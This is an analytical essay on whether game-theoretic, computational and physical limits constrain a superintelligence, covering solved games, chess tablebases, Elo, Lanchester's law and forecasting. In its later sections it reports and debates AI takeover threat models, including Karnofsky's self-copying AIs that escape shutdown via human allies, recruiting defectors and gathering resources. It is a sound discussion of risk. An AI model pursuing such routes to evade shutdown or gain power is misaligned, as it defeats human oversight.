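# Whether the limits of chess and of computation bound what a superintelligence can achieve

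## What can be proved about chess and other games

A superintelligence is an agent that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task but is still subject to physical law. People who disagree about how much such an agent could achieve often appeal to limits that mathematicians and computer scientists have proved. No player, however intelligent, can win chess in one move, and some problems would take any computer longer to solve than the universe has existed. Some people conclude from facts like these that certain goals are beyond any intelligence. Others accept the limits but place them far above human ability, or reply that a real contest need not follow the rules the proof assumes. Games are a good place to start because their exact rules allow exact proofs.

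In chess, White has 20 legal first moves, because each of the eight pawns can advance one or two squares and each of the two knights can jump to two squares. None of these moves gives check, which proves that White cannot win in one move. The earliest possible checkmate, known as fool's mate, comes on Black's second move. White advances the f-pawn and the g-pawn, which opens a diagonal to White's king, and Black's queen mates along it. Almost any other two moves by White prevent this.

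The rules of chess allow White to win, and White often does, but a flawless Black may always be able to prevent it. Nobody knows whether White can force a win from the starting position, because finding out would take too much computation. Players are therefore limited by the rules, by their opponents and by the computation required. Better players still cannot do what the rules exclude. An opponent can stop a player only by continuing to find good moves. Faster machines and better methods ease the limit on computation, which affects both players.

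### Minimax and the value of a game

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a theorem about chess in 1913. Its modern form covers every game in which two players take turns, chance plays no part, nothing is hidden and play must end. In any such game, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. The theorem applies to chess because the international rules end a game in a draw once each side has made 75 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Game theorists call the result of perfect play by both sides the game value.

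The argument runs backwards from the end. A finished game has a known result. One move earlier, the player to move picks the best of the known results, so that position has a known result too, and the same step repeats until it reaches the start. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, gives the rule as a formula. Write V(p) for the value of position p to the side about to move, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and write p·m for the position after move m. Then:

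V(p) = the result itself, if the game is over at p

V(p) = the largest of −V(p·m) over all legal moves m, otherwise

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and what is good for the opponent is bad for the player who just moved. This procedure is called minimax. Deep Blue and Logistello, the programs that beat humans at chess and Othello in 1997, both used descendants of it, according to the documentation of the Othello program Egaroucid. Such programs look a limited number of moves ahead and then estimate the value of the resulting position, so even their very strong play proves very little about the game.

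A game small enough to solve by hand shows what a game's value limits and what it doesn't. White chooses Left or Right, Black replies, and the game ends. The table gives the results for White.

| White's move | Results of Black's possible replies | Against the best reply | Average against a random reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0, 0, +1 | 0 | +1/3 |
| Right | +1, +1, +1, −1 | −1 | +1/2 |

Minimax chooses Left, and the game value is 0. If Black finds the right replies, White cannot get more than a draw, however intelligent White is. This is true even if Black has less general ability than White.

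White can exceed the cap once Black makes mistakes. A Black player who replies at random loses a third of the games after Left and three quarters of the games after Right, the move that minimax rejects. White's average result is also higher after Right. Minimax play protects against the strongest opponent but does not always get the best average result against a weak one. The ceiling, meaning the best result that any agent could reach at a task under stated conditions, therefore depends partly on the opponent.

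Tic-tac-toe has a low ceiling, and people have already reached it. The game has only a few thousand positions, perfect play gives a draw, and many children learn to force one. A child who has learned this will draw every game against a superintelligence. Headroom, the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling, is therefore zero.

Zermelo's theorem doesn't cover rock-paper-scissors because both players choose at once, and any fixed choice loses to somebody who guesses it. Players can instead use a mixed strategy, a rule for choosing at random with set probabilities. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a value if mixed strategies are allowed. If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the value is 0. A player secures it by choosing each throw with probability 1/3, because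 the average is then (1/3)(+1) + (1/3)(0) + (1/3)(−1) = 0 whatever the opponent does. Modeling the mind of a player who chooses this way therefore gives no advantage. But against a person who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always throwing paper wins an average of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 a round.

### Three grades of solution

A game is solved when somebody has proved its value, which is the result with perfect play. Researchers distinguish three grades of solution. An ultra-weak solution proves the value but need not provide a strategy for achieving it. The standard example is Hex, in which two players place stones on a board and try to connect opposite sides. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first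 player would also win, which is a contradiction. Since Hex has no draws, the first player must win with perfect play, but nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards.

A weak solution also gives a strategy that achieves the value from the starting position. A strong solution gives perfect play from every position that can arise, including those reached only through blunders.

The grades of solution require very different amounts of search, as Takizawa measured for Connect Four. A weak solution needs about 96 million positions under ideal conditions, where the search always tries the best move first. A strong solution covers 4.5 trillion, some 47,000 times as many. Takizawa also proposed an intermediate grade, the semi-strong solution, which covers every position that can arise while at least one player makes no mistakes. It needs about 500 million positions.

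Most of the saving comes from a method called alpha-beta search. Suppose White has already found a move that secures a draw and is now examining an alternative. As soon as White finds one Black reply that beats the alternative, White can discard that alternative without looking at Black's other replies. With b moves available in each position and a search d moves deep, the full tree has roughly b^d positions. Alpha-beta examines only about b^(d/2) of them if it always tries the best move first. For ten moves per position and a depth of 20, that is 10^10 positions instead of 10^20.

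A weak solution guarantees only that a player who follows it from the start will do no worse than the game's value, but it need not show how to punish an opponent's mistake.

### Checkers and Othello

The two largest popular games with announced solutions are both draws. *Checkers is solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) reported a weak solution of checkers (draughts on the 8 × 8 board), after a computation that had run, with one long interruption, since 1989. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions. In his account of the project, Schaeffer (2007) wrote that it was naïve to start, given that number and the computers of the time.

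They recorded whether each position with up to ten pieces on the board was won, lost or drawn, starting with one piece and working up. The resulting database holds 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes. A second program searched forward from the opening until each line reached the database, which happens fairly soon in checkers because captures are compulsory. They needed to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves. The forward search covered roughly 10^14 positions, about one in five million of all possible checkers positions.

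The group checked its results for consistency, and others independently verified parts of them. The project also shows how computing time can become less of an obstacle. The database for up to eight pieces took seven years to compute, from 1989 to 1996. When the group started again in 2001, the same work took a month.

Checkers players came close to perfect play long before anyone proved what result it leads to. They drew so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers began choosing the first three moves at random. Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues call the greatest player who ever lived, lost three games between 1950 and 1991. Yet by 1996 their program Chinook was much stronger than any human player. Mistakes as rare as Tinsley's still give a stronger player chances to win.

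Othello is much larger, with around 10^28 positions by the usual estimate. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, announced that it too is a draw. He first listed all 2,958,551 distinct positions with 50 empty squares, counting mirror images as one and leaving out those with no legal move. The Othello program Edax estimated the result of each, and he picked 2,587 whose estimates, if all correct, would prove the draw. To check those estimates, he had Edax exactly solve about 1.5 billion positions that can arise later from them, with 36 empty squares. Where an exact result contradicted an estimate, the procedure generated further positions to solve. The search visited about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in all.

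Much of the computing went into positions in which one side already seemed clearly ahead. A strong player would dismiss these positions at a glance, but Takizawa argues that they must be checked to prove a solution.

The Othello result has been only partly verified. Richard Delorme, the author of Edax, read Takizawa's changes to the program and approved them in November 2023, in the computer chess forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (ernest, 2023). Another participant had worried that the modified program might still use shortcuts that skip relevant moves. Delorme answered that Edax turns those shortcuts off in its final, exact stage, and he ran 37 test positions with and without the change. This checked the code but did not repeat the computation. When the Information Processing Society of Japan's explainer *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (2024), published in March 2024, was written, Takizawa's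 paper had not passed peer review or been independently replicated. No full re-run appears to have been published since. Takizawa released his data and programs, used error-correcting memory for most of the work and thinks a stray fault is very unlikely to change the result. Expert players had also predicted a draw. The result is probably right, but it has been independently checked less than the checkers result.

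### What is known of chess

Nobody has solved chess, even ultra-weakly, but tablebases give perfect knowledge of its endings. A tablebase is a strong solution for every position with at most a given number of pieces, including kings and pawns. Its makers compute it backwards, in much the way described for checkers. A free tablebase for all positions with up to seven pieces has been available for years, as revoof announced for Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. It takes up over 18 terabytes, and each additional piece increases the storage more than a hundredfold, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*.

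A game of chess begins with 32 pieces, and the current tables cover positions with at most eight. In February 2026 Lichess, a free chess site, released tables for a large subset of the eight-piece positions that come up in practice. These tables, described in Lichess' *Op1*, fill 63 tebibytes. No complete eight-piece set exists yet. Ronald de Man, who devised the format of the seven-piece tables, estimated in TalkChess' *Tablebase suggestion* (2026) that the largest eight-piece tables without pawns would need a machine with about 37 terabytes of shared memory.

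The best estimate of the number of legal chess positions is John Tromp's, in *On the number of chess positions*. He drew a million random positions from a larger set of known size and, with Peter Österlund's help, determined which of them a legal game could reach. About 5.6 per cent were reachable, which gives an estimate of (4.79 ± 0.04) × 10^44. Tromp reports in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44* that the estimate was still about 4.8 × 10^44 after he extended the sample to two million.

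From this number the cost of a strong solution by brute force is easy to work out. Suppose a machine settles 10^18 positions a second, which is roughly the number of elementary operations that the largest supercomputers perform in that time. It would need 4.8 × 10^26 seconds, or about 1.5 × 10^19 years, a billion times the present age of the universe. A machine a million times faster would still need a thousand times the age of the universe. (These figures are for the ordinary board. For chess on boards of any size, without a limit on the number of moves, the cost provably grows exponentially.)

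A weak solution could be far cheaper, as the solved games suggest.

| Game | Positions | Positions searched for a weak solution | Game value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10^12 | 9.6 × 10^7, under ideal conditions | First player wins |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | about 10^14 | Draw |
| Othello | about 10^28 | 1.5 × 10^18 | Draw, by Takizawa's proof |
| Chess | about 4.8 × 10^44 | Unsolved | Unknown |

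In each of the three solved games, the exponent of the number of positions searched is 63 to 68 per cent of the exponent of the total number of positions. Three games are weak evidence that chess would follow the same pattern, but if it did, a weak solution would require searching roughly 10^28 to 10^30 positions. The imaginary machine would need between several hundred and several tens of thousands of years. That is out of reach today, but it is far less than 10^19 years, and a better method could reduce it further. Schaeffer and colleagues expected chess to remain unsolved for a long time without new technology. Takizawa guesses that chess may be the next great game to be weakly solved, though perhaps only after a theoretical breakthrough.

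Most experts expect perfect play in chess to end in a draw, partly because stronger players draw more often. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, its program AlphaZero won 155 games against the chess engine Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. Testers of current engines usually start from openings that already favour one side, because games from the normal position are drawn too often to tell two versions apart. Even from unbalanced openings, Stockfish drew 22,476 of 50,000 very fast games (45 per cent) against a copy of itself with access to endgame tables, in one run posted on TalkChess.

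The rules of chess also suggest that perfect play ends in a draw. A small advantage is often not enough to win, since a king and a single knight cannot force mate against a bare king, and many endings with an extra pawn are drawn. White's first move is worth less than a pawn by most estimates. None of this proves that chess is a draw, because strong engines could share a blind spot, and White might have a winning plan too deep for any of them to find. The checkers tables include a ten-piece position in which the forced win takes 279 single moves, which no human would find by judgment.

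### What is left for a better player

If a game is a draw under perfect play, a superintelligence can only draw against a perfect opponent, as can anyone else who knows the solution. Greater intelligence can still help against an imperfect opponent. In a game too large to solve, neither side can look up the right move, so the side that makes fewer mistakes has the advantage.

The usual measure of that difference is the Elo rating, a number for playing strength that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the expected score of A, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 1/2, is

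E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player's expected score is 50 per cent against an equally rated opponent and about 91 per cent against one rated 400 points lower. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while the top engines are above 3600 on computer rating lists. Human and engine ratings come from different pools of opponents, so the comparison is rough, but taken at face value, a gap of 700 points gives the best human an expected score below 2 per cent. If chess is a draw with perfect play, the human could have drawn each of the lost games, but even the best players would rarely find all the moves needed.

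Ratings bunch together among players close to perfect play. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, but counting the draws it scored 57 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of only 52 rating points. To illustrate how far a strong engine could be from perfect play, suppose that chess is a draw when both sides play perfectly, and that the engine draws nine games out of ten against a particular perfect player and loses the tenth. The perfect player then scores 55 per cent, a lead of about 35 points. Nobody knows what fraction of games the engine would really draw, since there is no perfect player to test it against.

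Endgame tables allow a small version of the experiment because they give perfect play in the endings they cover. In the 50,000-game run, this perfect knowledge added almost nothing to what Stockfish could already do. The copy that could consult the tables came out ahead by 1.26 points, with a margin of error of 1.46. Looking up positions takes time, which may have hidden some of the benefit, and the test covers only the last phase of the game.

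A perfect player could also score better against a particular opponent by choosing, among the moves that keep the draw, those after which that opponent tends to make mistakes. Even a strong solution of chess would not provide the knowledge of the opponent that this requires. In odds games, where the stronger player starts without one of its pieces, the result depends even more on the opponent's mistakes, because the stronger player's starting position may be theoretically lost.

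## The view that some goals are out of reach of any intelligence

Humans cannot foresee what a much smarter mind would think of, and people who doubt that anyone can set limits for a superintelligence often cite this. But a proof of impossibility doesn't require such foresight. For example, a chess player who has only a king left can never give checkmate, because the king could attack the enemy king only from a neighbouring square, and the rules forbid it to move there. This reasoning covers every way of playing the king, including ways that no human would understand.

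### The general argument

Write S for the set of all strategies open to a player and T for the set of all strategies open to the opponent. Each pair, s from S and t from T, leads to some result. A goal can then be out of reach in two ways:

- It is excluded if no pair (s, t) leads to it.
- It is unforceable if the opponent has at least one strategy t* that prevents it, whichever s the player chooses.

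The rules of chess make it impossible to checkmate with a lone king, or for White to checkmate on the first move, even if the opponent helps. A win at tic-tac-toe is possible but can't be forced, and careless opponents often allow one.

Any mind that plays the game chooses some s from S. A more intelligent one chooses better, but it cannot do better than the best member of S. Invention does not enlarge S. A chemist who discovers a drug has found a compound that was possible all along, so the discovery adds only to the options people know about. Because S also includes options nobody has discovered, an argument that covers only the known ones proves nothing about S as a whole.

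Missing information limits a player in a similar way, because a player can respond only to what it observes. Suppose two equally common diseases cause identical symptoms and need opposite treatments. Without a further test, any doctor, human or not, will choose the right treatment half the time on average. A more intelligent doctor might devise a test that nobody had thought of, but would still have to carry it out.

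### Hoel's no-win scenario

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2021) applies this kind of reasoning to a superintelligence that tries to take over the world. He doubts that a general superintelligence is possible, because getting better at some tasks tends to make an intelligence worse at others. But for the sake of argument, he assumes an agent 100 times smarter than humans at every kind of problem humans work on, and asks whether it could always find a clever way to win, as the hero of a television series does.

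Hoel begins with chess, where he thinks the best human players could hope for at most a draw against such an agent on equal terms. But if it has only its king and pawns against a full set of pieces, even an unpractised player like Hoel can beat it by trading off pieces until nothing is left. Nobody has proved this, since the position has 25 pieces and endgame tables cover at most eight. It is still hard to doubt, partly because the player with the full set needs so little skill.

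Hoel then turns to StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. He grants that a superintelligence would win easily from an equal start, but he expects great human players to beat it consistently if it starts 30 seconds late. Thinking 100 times faster would not make up for the delay, because the game would still run at the same speed. An early lead also grows, since players spend resources on gathering more resources. The 30 seconds is Hoel's estimate, and he reports no test of it.

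He concludes from StarCraft that intelligence tends to matter less as games become more complex, because small disturbances grow, useful data becomes scarce, and numbers and position count for more. This argument is only partly convincing, since chess is far more complex than tic-tac-toe, yet intelligence matters much more in it. Complexity makes prediction harder for the stronger player, but it also gives the weaker player more chances to make mistakes.

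The last step in Hoel's argument is an imaginary game he calls Conquer the World. A lone agent starts with whatever resources it has and must conquer every nation on Earth without dying. He compares it to a StarCraft game in which the superintelligence has a single drone and humanity's bases already cover the map. He argues that no strategy wins consistently, because the real world has "many tasks with no shortcuts". He likens the game to the Kobayashi Maru, a simulated battle in Star Trek designed to be unwinnable, though one cadet beats it by rewriting the program.

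Hoel gives three reasons why there is often no shortcut: chaos, a lack of data, and the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. He says that people fail to find a better method in such cases because none exists.

### How much skill makes up for numbers

A simple model of battle shows how heavily numbers can count. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published it in 1916, and M. Osipov developed the same mathematics independently in Russia. Let m and n be the numbers of surviving units on two sides. Let a be the rate at which one unit of the first side destroys enemy units, and b the same rate for the second side. Then:

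dm/dt = −b·n

dn/dt = −a·m

Each side shrinks at a rate set by the enemy's numbers and effectiveness. It follows that the quantity a·m² − b·n² stays constant during the battle, because its rate of change is 2am(−bn) − 2bn(−am) = 0. If it is positive at the start, the second side reaches zero while the first still has survivors. A first side that starts with m₀ units against n₀ therefore wins if

a/b > (n₀/m₀)²

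This is Lanchester's square law, under which a side outnumbered ten to one needs units 100 times as effective to break even. The factor is 100 because the larger side fires ten times as many shots, and each of its units lasts ten times as long because the enemy's fire is spread over ten times as many targets. The table shows a battle of 100 units against 1,000.

| Effectiveness of each of the 100 units, relative to one of the 1,000 | Winner | Survivors |
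|---|---|---|
| 10 times | The 1,000 | 949 |
| 50 times | The 1,000 | 707 |
| 100 times | Neither | 0 |
| 200 times | The 100 | 71 |

Fighters ten times as good as their opponents destroy only 51 of them before all dying. A single unit facing eight billion would have to be 6.4 × 10^19 times as good as its opponents to break even. If the world resembled Hoel's last game, no plausible amount of skill would be enough.

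The same formula makes the StarCraft example less certain. Suppose the late start leaves the superintelligence with 80 units against 100. It then needs units (100/80)² ≈ 1.56 times as effective, which better control might well provide. A handicap makes winning impossible only if it is too large for any level of skill to overcome, and that threshold has to be measured for each game.

Lanchester's model also assumes that neither side receives reinforcements, effectiveness stays constant, every unit can fire at any enemy, and both sides fight to the death without hiding or changing sides. If units cannot concentrate their fire, as when they fight one against one, the square law no longer applies, and a side outnumbered ten to one needs only ten times the effectiveness. Some slave-making ants seem to exploit this when they raid nests whose defenders far outnumber them. The biologists Franks and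 Partridge argued in 1993 that the ants release chemicals that break up the defence into one-on-one fights.

The model has weak support as a description of real wars. The defence analyst Joshua Epstein criticised it for leaving out withdrawal and for assuming that extra troops never get in each other's way. He also listed a dozen battles of the 19th and 20th centuries that the smaller force won. Greater numbers are still a real advantage. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian military theorist, concluded from past battles that even the most talented general in the Europe of his day would struggle against an enemy with twice his strength.

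### What a proof about a game needs in order to hold in the world

A result about a game or a model carries over to the world only under certain conditions:

- **A closed list of moves.** The model must include everything the agent could really do, since a missing option might reach the goal.
- **A fixed start.** The agent must begin with no more than the model gives it, and have no chance to improve its position before the contest begins.
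- **A known goal.** What the agent wants must be the same thing that the proof rules out.
- **An opponent able to use the advantage.** If the goal is only unforceable, somebody must actually play t*, the strategy that prevents it.

The model need not be accurate in every detail, because an agent that fails even when the model gives it more options than the world does will also fail in the world. Some physical limits therefore hold without any detailed model of the agent. Mars is never closer than about 55 million kilometres, and nothing travels faster than light, so no agent on Earth can affect anything on Mars in under three minutes. Physical law rules this out even when the agent has no opponent.

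### Whether the conditions hold for Conquer the World

Conquer the World has no fixed list of moves. A StarCraft drone can do only what the program allows, but an agent in the world can also trade, take paid work, make promises and persuade people. Nobody could list everything it could do, and Hoel doesn't try. His general obstacles make it plausible that many tasks have no shortcut, but they do not show that taking power is one of them.

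A defender of Hoel could answer that people should not assume a shortcut exists when nobody can describe one. Chess gives this answer some support. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, points out that the program AlphaZero played at a superhuman level but revealed no secret shortcuts to winning and no attacks that cannot be defended against. Its main lessons for human players were arguably small, such as pushing the outermost king's-side pawn a little more often. But chess has a fixed set of moves that people have studied for centuries, so it is a weaker guide to fields such as biology, where researchers are still discovering what is possible.

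Hoel also asks how an agent could conquer the world if it cannot even predict next week's weather. One reader replied under his essay that the agent doesn't need to predict the weather if its plan works in any weather. A commenter on Jeffrey Heninger's *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023), a post about how chaos limits prediction, similarly suggested that one could ask a superintelligence for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

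The best reply is that such plans usually need more resources. Suppose an expedition needs 10 trucks in dry weather and 15 in wet weather. A commander with 15 trucks can ignore the forecast, but one with 12 has to gamble on dry weather. An agent that starts with very few resources is in the second commander's position. Unlike the weather, human opponents can also adapt to a plan once they notice it.

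### Whether the starting position stays fixed

Hoel's comparison depends most on the single drone, which is also the easiest part to dispute, because an agent can gather resources before any open conflict. The same reader noted that Genghis Khan and Alexander had both been in a position to conquer the world, but added that both were princes who started with vast resources.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, describes conquerors who began with small forces of their own. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, usually had about a thousand European soldiers and was heavily outnumbered in most of his battles. Yet by 1513 he had largely completed a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire with an army made up almost entirely of native allies.

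Lanchester's equations show why allies matter so much. Suppose that 100 units, each four times as effective as an enemy unit, face 1,000. To win, they must cut the enemy's numerical advantage from ten to one to below two to one. Each enemy unit that changes sides shrinks one army and enlarges the other, so 267 defections are enough, leaving 733 against 367, if the defectors fight as well as the units they join. Without defections, the smaller side would need units 100 times as effective.

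In Hoel's defence, none of these conquerors began alone. Afonso received reinforcements and support from Portugal, and Cortés landed with soldiers and weapons. Disease also weakened the peoples whom Cortés and Francisco Pizarro conquered, though it played no part in Afonso's success. An agent is also weakest while it is still gathering resources, so a watchful opponent can stop it early. The examples show that a small force can grow by recruiting allies, but not that a single agent with nothing could.

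Software can also grow through copying, even if no single copy is smarter than a human. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, assumes an AI system that can do whatever a human can do from a computer, and that costs far more to train than to run. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That number equals 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, which might take their number into the billions.

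Copies still need computers, and at first those belong to the company that trained the system, which can switch them off. Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would probably find a way to protect itself from shutdown, for instance by getting human allies to rent servers for it. He supports this with scenarios that he admits are speculative. If he is wrong, the number of copies matters much less.

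Hoel later dropped the picture of a lone agent. In *I am Bing, and I am evil* (2023), written after Microsoft released a chatbot that threatened some of its users, he called general AI a threat to the human species. He wrote that "every individual AI is an army waiting to happen", because an escaped system could begin by copying itself a million times.

### Other goals and real opponents

Hoel claims that nobody can conquer the world consistently. The reader who mentioned Genghis Khan objected that this claim depends heavily on the word "consistently". A strategy that succeeds once in ten attempts is not consistent, but one success would be enough for the agent. A goal short of conquest might also be much easier, and this reader thought that an AI would gain more, with less risk, by making a safe niche for itself.

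Each extreme goal needs its own argument that it is out of reach. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the policy research organisation RAND Corporation, argues that wiping out humanity would not be easy. But an agent that failed to kill everyone could still gain control over the survivors. Vermeer's claim is also much weaker than the claim that extinction is impossible for any intelligence to bring about.

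Conquer the World also differs from StarCraft because humanity does not act as a single player, though Hoel treats it as one opponent that owns every base on the map and uses them all against the agent. Governments and companies compete with each other, and some might see an advantage in helping the agent. Even if humanity has a strategy that would stop any takeover, there may be no one able to carry it out.

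Another reader of Hoel's essay thought people were more likely to hand over power than to lose it in a war. This reader cited Yuval Noah Harari's book *Homo Deus*, which describes a future in which people cannot resist leaving decisions to a superior AI. If AIs made and carried out most decisions, people would become as helpless without them as they are now without electricity. An AI with its own goals would then start from the strong position, and humanity would face the no-win scenario.

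Hoel could answer that in this case people would have given up their advantage in numbers rather than been beaten by intelligence. They could refuse to give it up or keep the means to take power back, and as long as they did, an AI could not force a takeover. But they might do neither. Karnofsky expects the economic gains from AI to lead people to use it throughout the economy, potentially including direct control of large numbers of robots and weapons.

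## The view that the limits lie far above human ability

Many people who expect a superintelligence to be very powerful accept that every task has a limit, but doubt that humans are close to it. The speed of light, for example, has never prevented anyone from building a faster aeroplane. On this view, a limit matters in practice only if human performance is already near it, so the question is how much room for improvement each task leaves.

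### Two causes of small headroom

In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson describe two reasons the headroom above human ability can be small. Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, are so easy that humans do them almost perfectly. Others are so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly. Their example of a hard task is predicting chaotic systems such as the weather, where detailed forecasts more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than the historical averages for the place.

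Physics sometimes gives the limit directly. A heat engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature T_h and releases waste heat at T_c can turn at most 1 − T_c/T_h of the heat into work. For gas that enters a turbine at about 1,870 kelvin, with surroundings at 300 kelvin, the limit is 84 per cent. The best gas power stations reach about 64 per cent, so a heat engine working between those temperatures could get less than a third more electricity than they do from the same fuel.

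For most tasks nobody can calculate the best possible performance, and people's sense that they are close to it is poor evidence that they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, makes this point in a fictional dialogue, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025). A small-town chess player, Mr Humman, gives himself a 40 per cent chance against a visiting International Master, which under the Elo formula would put him only 70 points behind. The master beats him easily while editing an essay and playing two other games. Humman knows the main ideas of chess and concludes there is little left to learn, because he lacks the skill to see what the master does better.

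Another character in the dialogue points out that a human brain has to fit through the birth canal and runs on about 20 watts. These constraints make it likely that a better thinking machine is possible, but they don't show how much better it would do at a given task.

### How much room human expertise leaves

Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), asks what experts do better than beginners and whether a machine could do more of it. He draws on psychological research that attributes expertise mainly to pattern recognition and mental simulation. By recognising patterns, experts see at once what matters in a situation and what to do. When the situation is unfamiliar, they mentally simulate what might happen.

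One of his examples is a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement that he hadn't known about. He couldn't explain which of his expectations the fire had violated until a later interview.

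People learn such patterns through practice with quick, clear feedback. In a comparison of professions that Sotala cites, the psychologist James Shanteau listed weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among the good performers, and clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among the bad ones. An intelligence analyst may never find out whether a judgment was right. Poor performance can therefore occur because the subject is too unpredictable for anyone, which would mean a low limit on performance, or because the people working on it have had too little feedback to learn what is predictable.

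Machines can partly overcome the lack of feedback by forecasting past events. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), companies that build AI forecasters give them snapshots of old data and have them predict events whose outcomes are already known. The companies can then change the instructions and run the same questions again. Human forecasters can't do this if they remember what happened.

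Machines may also be better than people at mental simulation. The psychologist Gary Klein, whose research Sotala relies on, found that people's simulations rarely involved more than about three factors and six steps. Software has no such limit on its working memory, though a longer simulation is useful only if its model is accurate enough.

When experts do no better than beginners at a task, that does not show that either group has reached the limit of what is possible. Philip Tetlock spent years studying experts' long-term political forecasts and found them no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman concluded that the task was impossible. But in a large forecasting tournament that Tetlock later helped to run, a small group of "superforecasters" did far better than the other participants. According to Hindustan Times, they predicted events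 300 days ahead about as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Kahneman and Klein may still be right about forecasts over decades, which the tournament didn't test.

In the first draft of his paper, Sotala wrote that the limits of prediction seemed to set little meaningful upper bound on what AI could do. In the abstract of the revised version, he claims only that AI could still substantially improve on human intelligence. The weaker claim is easier to support, because evidence of human weaknesses shows that improvement is possible but not how large it could be.

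Like Karnofsky's point about copies, another argument that the limits lie far above human ability would hold even if no mind could be smarter than a human. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post, apparently the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, objected that the post had treated two questions as one, whether a superintelligence would know everything and whether it would far outperform humans. The commenter imagined an AI that can do whatever 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people could do together, each working at 100 times human speed and with trillions of robot bodies to control. Such a system could not predict next month's weather, but in one year it would do as much thinking as today's eight billion people do in 125,000 years. The example assumes an enormous amount of hardware, and nobody knows when anyone could build that much.

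### What else a task needs besides intelligence

More thinking doesn't always bring proportionally better results. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) how much extra intelligence helps when other things are in short supply. He lists five:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments take time.
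- **Data.** Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can today.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, clinical trials and people's habits all slow down change.
- **Physical law.** No design can get around it.

A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows how strongly slow steps can limit a fast thinker. Suppose thinking takes up a fraction f of the time a project needs, and an AI does that part k times as fast. The whole project then goes

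1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

times as fast. If thinking is 90 per cent of the work and the AI thinks 100 times as fast, the project speeds up about 9 times. Even infinitely fast thinking could not make it more than 10 times as fast.

Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. If unavoidable waiting stays fixed, a tenfold speed-up requires that it take up at most a tenth of the present time, which is a strong assumption for a field that depends on clinical trials. He argues that many constraints loosen in the long run, since researchers might, for example, find a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment. Slow cells and cautious regulators therefore mostly delay progress, while physical law and chaos set strict limits on what can be achieved.

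### The claim that humans are already near the ceiling

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, defend a stronger claim. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which brought great change without becoming a separate, superintelligent species. They accept that computers far surpass humans at chess, because chess rewards fast calculation, but they expect few real-world tasks to resemble it. They argue that in many areas chance causes errors that no skill could remove, and that human experts already perform close to the limit this sets.

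Narayanan and Kapoor also make two testable predictions. They don't expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams with simple software. They also don't expect it to do meaningfully better at persuading people to act against their own interests. They specify people's own interests because, they complain, participants in earlier tests of AI persuasion had to give up little or nothing, such as a small bonus that would go to charity, which many people give willingly.

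The Effective Altruism Forum essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* also predicts that superhuman systems will be less strange than people imagine. AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, yet it arrived at openings that people had played for centuries. Its developers found that its network computed many of the quantities human players use, such as which side has more material. World championship games show no sudden jump in accuracy in the 2000s or 2010s, even though players had strong chess programs to learn from. The essay also estimates, without testing this, that grandmasters would beat AlphaZero if it started without its queen. Similarly, it predicts that an AI designing fusion power plants would still have to run imperfect simulations and then experiments, though the AI might do both more efficiently than humans.

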